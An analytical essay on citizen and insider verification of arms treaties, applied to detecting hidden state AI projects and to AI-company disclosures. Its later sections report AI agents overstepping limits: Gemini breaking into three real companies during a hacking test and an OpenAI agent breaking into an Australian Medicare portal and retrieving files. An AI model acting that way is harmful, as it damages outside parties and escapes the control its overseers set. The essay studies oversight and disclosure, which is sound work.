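Rotblat revived the idea in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and inspectors had discovered how much Iraq had hidden. He called it societal verification. He thought checks with a 90 to 95 per cent chance of success were generally good enough for other weapons, but not for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few could blackmail the rest. In his view, technical methods alone would never be good enough, so citizens would have to help detect violations.

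The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty written by disarmament campaigners and circulated by the United Nations, put the idea into detailed legal text. When states negotiated a treaty to ban nuclear weapons in 2017, they considered a clause on societal verification but did not agree to it.

### From national law to an inspection

The model convention says that people "shall report any violations" to a new international agency, and that this duty overrides secrecy laws and employment contracts. Each member state would have to protect people who report, and could not arrest or prosecute them for doing so. Employers could not discriminate against them. Anyone who lost a case in a national court because of a report could appeal to the agency, whose decision would be final. Informants in danger would have a right to asylum in every other member state.

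The drafters put payment for important information in brackets, as an option. They also proposed that the agency could exempt violators from punishment, but only if they confessed before it heard about the violation from someone else. This could matter a great deal in a programme with many participants, because someone who thinks a colleague may confess tomorrow has a reason to confess today, whereas a reward that stays available lets him wait.

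People also have to learn what a violation looks like. The model convention would require states to include the rules in staff training. Melman suggested that the authority publish signs of a violation, such as particular machines or materials made to unusual dimensions, in technical journals. A worker with no idea what his factory produced might still recognise one of these signs, which would weaken compartmentation.

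Insiders also need a safe way to send a report. Bohn proposed telephone offices that took anonymous calls. Szilard wanted offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung asked scientists to design a free radio for every household, tuned to the authority's wavelength. Portnoy thought these proposals intruded too much on national sovereignty and preferred Melman's suggestion of using the ordinary post. Inspectors could send test letters from different parts of the country and treat any failure to arrive as evidence of a violation. But the test might not show whether the secret police had opened a letter, copied it and sent it on.

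Portnoy based his procedure for handling reports on the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications from individuals since 1953. The Commission rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government for comment, and only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. Under Portnoy's procedure, the authority would pass each report to a rival of the accused state, and the rival would compare it with its own satellite images and other intelligence. If the report still looked serious, the authority would ask the accused state to explain, and inspectors might visit. Sanctions would follow if the state could not clear itself and would not correct the violation.

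### Sorting true reports from false

Both Portnoy and Rotblat worried that false reports could overwhelm the system. Some would come from honest people who had misunderstood what they saw. A government with something to hide might also organise large numbers of hoaxes to discredit the authority or slow it down. Judging by the SEC's two most prolific informants, this could take little effort.

An invented example shows why one check is not enough. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 reports in a year, of which ten are true. Its first check passes 90 per cent of the true reports and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves nine true reports and about 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten of the remaining reports are false. A second check of the same quality, based on different evidence, would leave about eight true reports and one false one, but the two checks together would have rejected about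 two true reports.

Portnoy's human rights comparison is therefore only partly reassuring. A prisoner who complains about his treatment can describe what happened to him, and a court can question his jailers, but someone who reports a secret laboratory may have seen only indirect signs of it, such as lorries arriving at night.

Rotblat would ignore anonymous reports, investigate each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These rules would stop many hoaxes but also exclude people too frightened to give their names. The SEC's rule of paying only for results has a weakness when applied to weapons, because proof may take decades.

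### Citizens against their own state

Critics object that no major power will let its citizens decide for themselves when to be disloyal. Rotblat replied that reporting would stop being disloyal once the law required it. He also thought people needed to become loyal to mankind as well as to their country, just as they had learned to be loyal to nations as well as families. Portnoy makes the less demanding argument that states sign arms control treaties because they expect to benefit, so leaders can tell their citizens that reporting a violation protects the country. Even if few people then reported anything, a government that had spent years praising the treaty would find it harder to persuade its officials to break it.

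Both arguments depend on people believing that the treaty serves their country. An Iraqi in the 1990s who blamed UN sanctions for his family's hardship had little reason to believe it, even if he disliked Saddam.

Treaties would find it hardest to help insiders speak in closed societies. Rotblat imagines Saddam's Iraq facing a universal ban on nuclear weapons. If Iraq refused to join, other states would treat this as a declaration that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report violations, and only a few true reports would be needed.

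Iraq's later record suggests this is too hopeful. No scientist had gone abroad to talk to inspectors by the time war began in 2003, and security officers would have watched the door of a monitoring office in Baghdad.

Some writers have argued that dictatorships produce more informants because more people hate the government. Portnoy adds that Soviet citizens were used to helping enforce the law through people's guards and comrades' courts. But those institutions taught them to report their neighbours to the state, which is far less dangerous than reporting the state to foreigners.

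Rotblat expected citizens to be especially good at exposing nuclear weapons, because making or maintaining them takes many specialists. This argument is good for production but weaker for old warheads. Portnoy thought a small group of scientists and politicians might evade a total ban by assembling three or four suitcase-sized bombs. Abolition most needs insiders' help in such cases, which may also involve the fewest insiders. If 20 people kept such a secret for ten years, even Grimes's highest leak rate would give less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. A treaty would have to raise that rate almost fifteenfold to give an even chance of exposure.

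### Why states refuse transparency

Another weakness of Portnoy's plan is that it would give a rival state reports about secret but legal military work. The rival might then demand an inspection, supposedly to refute a report but really to spy. Portnoy recognised this danger and advised states to use popular reporting at first only as a supplement to other methods.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this problem affects arms control in general. In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches it. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the other state finds out at once. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. The cheat therefore faces punishment with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to the future, an agreement can deter cheating if:

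[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λT − k

*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the watching state can offer in return for compliance. *T* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than under punishment.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 20 per cent. Then τ must be at least 62.5 per cent. If arming is slower, so that λ is 10 per cent, a τ of 22 per cent is enough. Satellites and spies that offered a 30 per cent chance of detection could therefore support an agreement with the slower state, but the faster one would have to admit inspectors.

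Inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying, such as where to aim missiles or which officers are unhappy, and Coe and Vaynman mention that some may be spies who recruit sources or organise coups. Without these risks, the two states could always reach an agreement, because the faster one could allow more inspection until τ was high enough. But beyond some level of openness, the watching state would do better to attack than to keep its word, so the inspected state will refuse to go that far. In the example, an agreement is possible if that limit lies at 80 per cent but not if it lies at 50 per cent, even though both states would prefer one.

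Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its weapons, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreements limited large warships, which states could count by espionage alone. Most American-Soviet agreements in the Cold War likewise covered arms that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman give Kamel's defection too much credit for exposing Iraq's biological programme, but their explanation of why Iraq feared inspectors does not depend on that claim.

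The trade-off is worst for closed states. Inspections in a dictatorship may reveal corruption, shortages or discontent in the army, while inspectors in a country with a free press and privately owned factories learn little that is not already public. Closed states are also where insiders face the greatest danger and where outsiders most need their help.

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss citizen reporting, but their argument also applies to it. Citizens might expose less than inspectors, who learn the layout of a military base even when they find no violation there. Citizens with no violation to report need not send anything. But a government can't control what its people put in their letters. They could use the same channel to report banned weapons or a planned coup, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to find discontented officials. Portnoy suggested letting each government veto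 what the authority told its people, which would limit propaganda but not what informants wrote.

The trade-off can change over time. In a later book, Vaynman argues that when domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, creates uncertainty, rivals that already expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intrusive verification. If she is right, a change of government may help negotiators even when the new rulers reveal nothing about the past.

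### Social media and satellite images

The spread of mobile phones and social media revived hopes for inspection by the people. Bryan Lee, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, describes encouraging precedents in *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, published by WMD Junction. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people sent more than 2,500 reports by phone, and relief workers used them to decide where to go first. When two climbers disappeared in the Andes, online volunteers searched satellite images and directed rescuers to within 1,000 feet of the climbers' bodies.

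But nobody was trying to stop those volunteers. Lee points out that social media does not make an informant anonymous, and that states control their citizens' gateways to the internet. Rumours and deliberate falsehoods also spread on social media as easily as facts. He concludes that the technology will mostly help experts, and that help from "select people" would replace inspection by the people.

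This is roughly what happened when the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* applied the old name to work with large data sets, social media analysis and commercial satellite images. Corey Hinderstein, who had publicly identified the Natanz plant, chaired the group that wrote it.

In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (2022), Sara Al-Sayed argues that states have co-opted some of the most prominent societal verification work, and that this work now serves American and Western interests and does little to reduce nuclear danger. The Princeton workshop report, which she helped to write, describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. Most of the analysts, money and satellite companies are in the United States and Western Europe. Analysts tend to study countries that their own governments already distrust, and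 the press reports what they find. The coverage leads to calls for an investigation, which raises new questions for the analysts to study.

Her criticism of where analysts look is fair, but what they find can still be right. Hinderstein was right about Natanz, and it was useful to have a public finding that did not depend on American intelligence. The bigger drawback is that this kind of work does not protect insiders. Rotblat wanted citizens to be able to report their own governments safely. An analyst in Washington who studies pictures of an Iranian tunnel does not take an insider's risk, and her work does not make it any safer for an Iranian engineer to say what is inside.

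## Hidden AI projects: what machines show and what people know

Nobody appears to have publicly exposed a covert state AI programme yet, although people suspect they exist. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, for example, speculates that a large military complex could hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of mental work). Its author admits there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there.

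The lack of exposed cases is weak evidence that no secret AI programmes exist. A state that develops AI in secret breaks no arms control treaty, and an intelligence service that found the project might prefer to keep watching it quietly. Researchers who study how to detect hidden AI projects therefore have to rely on physics, chip sales and the history of weapons programmes.

### Chips, heat and missing traces

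Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which draw a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia AI chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for ten bombs a year draws about a thirtieth as much electricity, while a reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off about 25 times as much heat. Judged by power use and heat, a large AI project is therefore easier to detect than a secret enrichment plant but harder to detect than a reactor.

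A secret data centre leaves much less evidence behind than an enrichment site. Traces of enriched uranium remained in Iran's Kalaye workshop after renovation, but once the servers are gone from a data centre, swabbing the walls will not show what they computed. The product is a file, which the operators can copy elsewhere and delete. Proof would have to come from the chips, documents or people. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers usually need to write down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find written records.

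Purchases are a more promising source of evidence. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think it is feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre because there are so few suppliers.

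Chips that customers already have are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

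Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15 per cent of the chips, or about three million. It looked only for large facilities, so a thorough search would find more.

### What satellites can pick out

A data centre looks much like a warehouse except for its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket or hospital.

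The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with a calculation of how long each facility would take to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Four of the proposed agreements they compare limit the number of operations used in training, the process in which a model learns from data, and 10²⁴ is the strictest of these limits. The calculation assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated maximum.

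| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Data centres worldwide at least this large | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals | 1,325 to 30,000 | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9½ months |

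A project could therefore break this limit within a year from a building that satellites would probably miss. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. Reaching that in 9½ months would take 100,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide, so how far a treaty can rely on satellites depends largely on the limit it sets.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection threshold is thin. It comes from one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The study did not test facilities that somebody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but they think concealment could prevent detection even of some facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

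Electricity records can also help if the power company cooperates. A data centre uses roughly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have steady demand, and a site using 100 kilowatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

### Research that needs few chips

An AI project has to discover better methods as well as train models, and much of that research needs very little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

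Industry researchers report that many ideas that work well in small experiments fail in large models, and another study that Scher cites found that the benefits of several important innovations depended on the scale of training. A secret project could explore ideas almost undetected, but it might have to use more chips, and accept more risk of discovery, to find out which ones worked in large models.

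Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates that this requirement falls roughly threefold a year. If that continued, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and satellites might no longer reliably detect it. A treaty that restricted research would presumably slow this trend. Without such restrictions, a project too large to hide when states signed the treaty could become small enough to hide a few years later.

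### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Since machines can be hard to find, proposals for AI treaties also depend on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying. Three use security features or sensors in and around the chips, and much of that technology still needs development. The other three, which states could introduce fairly quickly, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider satellite images useful only as a supplement to these six.

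A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so. Interviews can reveal violations that employees mean to hide, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them. Scher lists research into lie detection as an option, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraph tests to be reliable for screening.

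National intelligence covers recruited sources, intercepted communications and hacking. Unlike the other two methods, it can work without the suspected state's cooperation. Smaller members of a treaty would have to rely on the major powers to watch each other.

Many kinds of workers could know about an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues list builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and employees in purchasing, finance and law, as well as AI researchers. But an electrician there may see only an ordinary computer hall, because the same chips can run a legal commercial service, just as Biopreparat's fermenters could make medicines.

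Insiders can also strengthen technical checks. A state that wants to deceive sensors needs engineers to tamper with them, and it may need specialist contractors for an unusual hiding place. Any of these people might talk. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

### Protecting people who report

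In an appendix on whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues consider what happens when a government tries to stop its citizens from reporting. Encryption protects a message as it crosses the internet, but it doesn't protect someone who types the message in front of a hidden camera or on a computer the state has tampered with. Speaking in person, in a building the inspectors control, is safer.

Visiting such a building could incriminate an employee, as a private interview could in Iraq before the 2003 war. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the state to send relevant employees regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. All visits would be equally long, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away.

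The state might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. To guard against this, inspectors could look up employees' publications and social media accounts, test whether they know what their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. An impostor could also use the visit to reveal the deception.

The visits could help to overcome compartmentation, because an employee who knows nothing of a violation may still know that a declaration is false. Suppose a state declares that a cluster of chips spent March training a weather model, but an engineer on the weather team knows that his team had the chips for only a week. During his visit, he uses a guarded computer, whose screen neither his employer nor the inspectors can see, to read the part of the declaration that covers his work. He tells the inspectors that this part is wrong, so they know where to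 look next even though he has never heard of the secret project.

A fixed list of questions would limit what inspectors could learn about trade secrets and military work. Employees could tell their own government if inspectors pressed them for more. These safeguards would partly ease the fear of spying that makes states refuse inspections.

The visits would be impractical for some large companies. TSMC and Amazon's cloud computing business each have about 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose whom to see. Baker and colleagues also concede that a determined state might find enough loyal people to staff a hidden project and keep everyone else unaware of it.

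Regular visits help hide who is talking, but what inspectors do afterwards can still point to the source. If they turn up at a site that 20 people knew about, the security service has only 20 suspects. If a project lies entirely outside the organisations that a state has declared, none of its staff will be on the inspectors' list of people to visit. The list might include their former colleagues, who could mention that several good researchers had left for jobs they would not discuss.

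### How many people would know

Developers of some well-known models have published lists of contributors, and Baker and colleagues counted the names. For a hypothetical secret project with the same number of people, the table uses Grimes's leak model to estimate the chance that at least one person talks. It uses his lowest and highest leak rates, 4.09 and 245 per million people per year.

| Model | Contributors | Leak within 1 year: low / high rate | Leak within 10 years: low / high rate |
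|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 0.1% / 7% | 1% / 49% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 0.2% / 11% | 2% / 70% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 0.5% / 23% | 5% / 93% |

The lists understate how many people would know something. OpenAI's list, for example, leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied its computers, and none of the three is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. But the Soviet biological weapons programme apparently leaked more slowly than even Grimes's lowest rate. For a secret project in a police state, the figures at the low end, which are very small, are probably the better guide.

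Even at the highest rate, a project as large as any of these would probably get through its first year without a leak. Hundreds of potential whistleblowers seriously threaten a ten-year project, but they offer little protection against one that needs only a few months.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California has proposed one of the strictest agreements. Its staff believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much cleverer than people at all mental tasks, could lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, monitor those that use more than 10²², and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.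 They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

The draft also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. This limit is about 600 times smaller than the smallest clusters that satellites can reliably detect. To find smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Their methods for checking the ban on research, which may leave even less physical evidence, include interviews and whistleblowers.

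In his later paper, Scher examines 28 ways to check restrictions on research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests anonymous reporting, financial rewards and asylum for a whistleblower's family, all of which supporters of societal verification proposed decades ago for nuclear weapons.

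Scher also proposes that world leaders announce that taking part in a covert AI project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites a precedent from 1973, when the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who was hiding a project could make the same announcement, but it would give his staff a reason to disobey him.

Scher's other ideas include undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project, and international search warrants modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no state has ever used. He ranks whistleblowers above other methods based on his judgement of what should work, since there are no exposed AI programmes to test the ranking against.

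### Plan A and the chips China could divert

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the basic agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit.

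The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI has traced only 78 per cent to owners, but it relies largely on public information. Under the plan, investigators would have customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. Nobody has tried such a search, so the estimate is untested.

A supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing China could hide if it started diverting chips a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently. The group gives an 80 per cent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents.

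A fraction of 1 per cent can therefore still be a very large project. If each chip used as much power as an H100, 500,000 chips would draw 500 megawatts. China would have to split them among at least 50 sites to keep each site too small for satellites to detect reliably, or fewer if newer chips used less power. Each site would need builders, technicians and guards, so spreading the chips out to make them harder to see from above would also increase the number of people who could reveal the project.

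According to the AI Futures Project, a covert project would not be worth attempting because it would have less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. One reader objected that China might gain from slowing America down, even if its secret project failed. But the agreement would also slow China's declared projects. The objection is strongest if China expects little punishment if caught, which is the problem Iklé described in 1961.

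Another critic doubted that controls on large data centres would be enough, because researchers might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. A second reader replied that about 90 per cent of progress in AI methods depends on large amounts of computing. If the critic is right, either government could run such a system without the other knowing, and neither could check the other's compliance by counting chips.

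### Fear and loyalty

Insiders in an AI project might have a stronger motive to speak than those in most weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who builds a nuclear bomb may believe that it protects his family, but patriotism gives an AI researcher less reason to keep quiet if he thinks his work could kill everyone, including his own family.

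The survey does not show how many of those researchers would report their own government. Managers of a covert project could also exclude anyone who had expressed such fears. They could tell recruits that a foreign rival was about to build the same thing, much as Soviet officials told biologists that the United States had an aggressive programme. A researcher who believed this might think stopping was more dangerous than continuing.

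Criminal penalties would deter some people from joining a hidden project. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. But those who joined anyway would probably be unusually committed or under orders, and if they later decided to report the project, they would have to admit to a crime. A treaty would need to offer immunity to get them to speak.

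The small number of experts should help investigators. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Intelligence services could keep track of many of them, and might notice if dozens stopped publishing or moved to the same city.

### When machines do the research

AI companies are already automating parts of their engineers' and researchers' work. If this continues, a secret project will need fewer people. Even at Grimes's highest leak rate, a team of 50 would have about a 1 per cent chance of a leak in its first year and 11 per cent over ten years. A state can also run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow and keep them all inside the building, whereas a human researcher may defect with what he knows.

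Baker and colleagues expect that projects will still need some people to lead them, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. They also suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this training, but somebody would have to do or order this, and that person could talk. This is a much weaker safeguard than having hundreds of human researchers who could talk, since one trusted engineer might be enough to remove the training.

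Automation could also make inspection easier in declared organisations. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. If an AI system were doing the research, inspectors could use automated tools to search its work for banned experiments. Few human scientists would tolerate such searches of their own work. Inspectors could do this only in data centres they had found. Scher concludes that once AI can do most of the research itself, a covert project will need chips but hardly any human experts.

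*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make disinformation widespread and may make electronic communications less secure. But security services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources. If these meetings become more dangerous while AI projects employ fewer people, each remaining insider will be more valuable but harder to reach.

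### How long a project needs

In the weapons cases where new rulers supplied the proof, the public took 7 to 21 years to learn the main facts. An AI project might finish much sooner. At the rate in the table above, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in four weeks. Reaching that limit would not by itself produce superintelligence, since developers have already trained models with several times as much compute.

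Estimates of how long a project would need to seriously threaten other states are longer and much less certain. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave time for a defector to come forward, and perhaps for a change of government. But the calculation assumes that the agreement slows progress in AI methods, and Alexander warns that no such agreement could work once ordinary university computers were powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

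Plan A would use the delay to make AI safe before a hidden project could catch up. It expects confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because it expects lie detectors to improve. If they don't, that confidence will have to rest more on chip records and on people who choose to talk.

Late disclosure may also achieve less with AI than it did with weapons. Inspectors in South Africa could check how much uranium the country had enriched, and Syria's new government could show inspectors fuel rods behind a wall. A new government that wanted to give up a secret AI model could hand over the chips and delete the files, but it might be unable to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

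## AI company insiders: what they have revealed and what protects them

No covert state AI programme has come to light, but a few of the problems that AI companies kept quiet have later become public. Although none was a secret on the scale of a weapons programme, these cases are the closest available evidence on who learns of problems inside an AI developer and who makes them public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

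When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A.

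That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

In this case an insider disclosed the problem first, and press coverage made the company back down. Kokotajlo was easier to believe than most of the weapons insiders because his evidence was OpenAI's own contract. But he exposed a rule that kept employees quiet rather than a hidden project.

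### Gemini's break-ins

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers, had told it to retrieve information from a fictional company. The model was not supposed to have internet access but did, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the companies as real.

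Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Google contacted the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google told the public only on 18 September, when it confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal. Google thought the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

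An outside evaluator therefore seems to have told Google, and the public learned of it from the press. The newspaper's original source is not public, so an insider may have helped, but reporters already had an obvious reason to ask about Google because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents involving Irregular. Irregular was not an independent inspector, since the fault lay in its own tests and the developers were its clients.

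### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicines, without all the safeguards of its public products. The agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

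The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
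| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence service and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |

OpenAI discovered the break-in itself, but only because the victim of a different break-in had reported it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. It then searched the records of billions of earlier runs and found activity on the websites of four Australian public bodies.

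OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six example cases that apparently did not include the Medicare break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this is because the framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track".

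OpenAI also controlled what the government heard. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia*, much of which IT-Online reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the minister's briefing was wrong because it relied on the company's first account.

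The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which was prone to hoaxes. Portnoy and Rotblat feared that, under an arms control treaty, false reports would bury true ones. In this case, a true report from a well-known company went unread for almost 36 hours.

The government was also reluctant to publicise the break-in. On 18 September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about it later that month. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

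### Whistleblower law in December 2026

Suppose an OpenAI employee in California had learned of the Medicare break-in in mid-August and wanted to warn the Australian government at once. None of the AI whistleblower laws in force in December 2026 would clearly protect him, and neither would the bill before the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union rules | Federal bill (not yet law) |
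|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety risks | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond to a specific danger |
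| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and investigators in the company | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, and legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law | The job back, and double the lost pay |

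SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. Unless the developer has broken this law, employees can report only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The Medicare break-in fell far below these thresholds. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law does not cover the guards, builders and purchasing staff who might notice an undeclared data centre, because assessing safety risks is not their job.

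SB 53 would not have protected Kokotajlo's right to warn the public either, since it covers only reports to the authorities and within the company. But it makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

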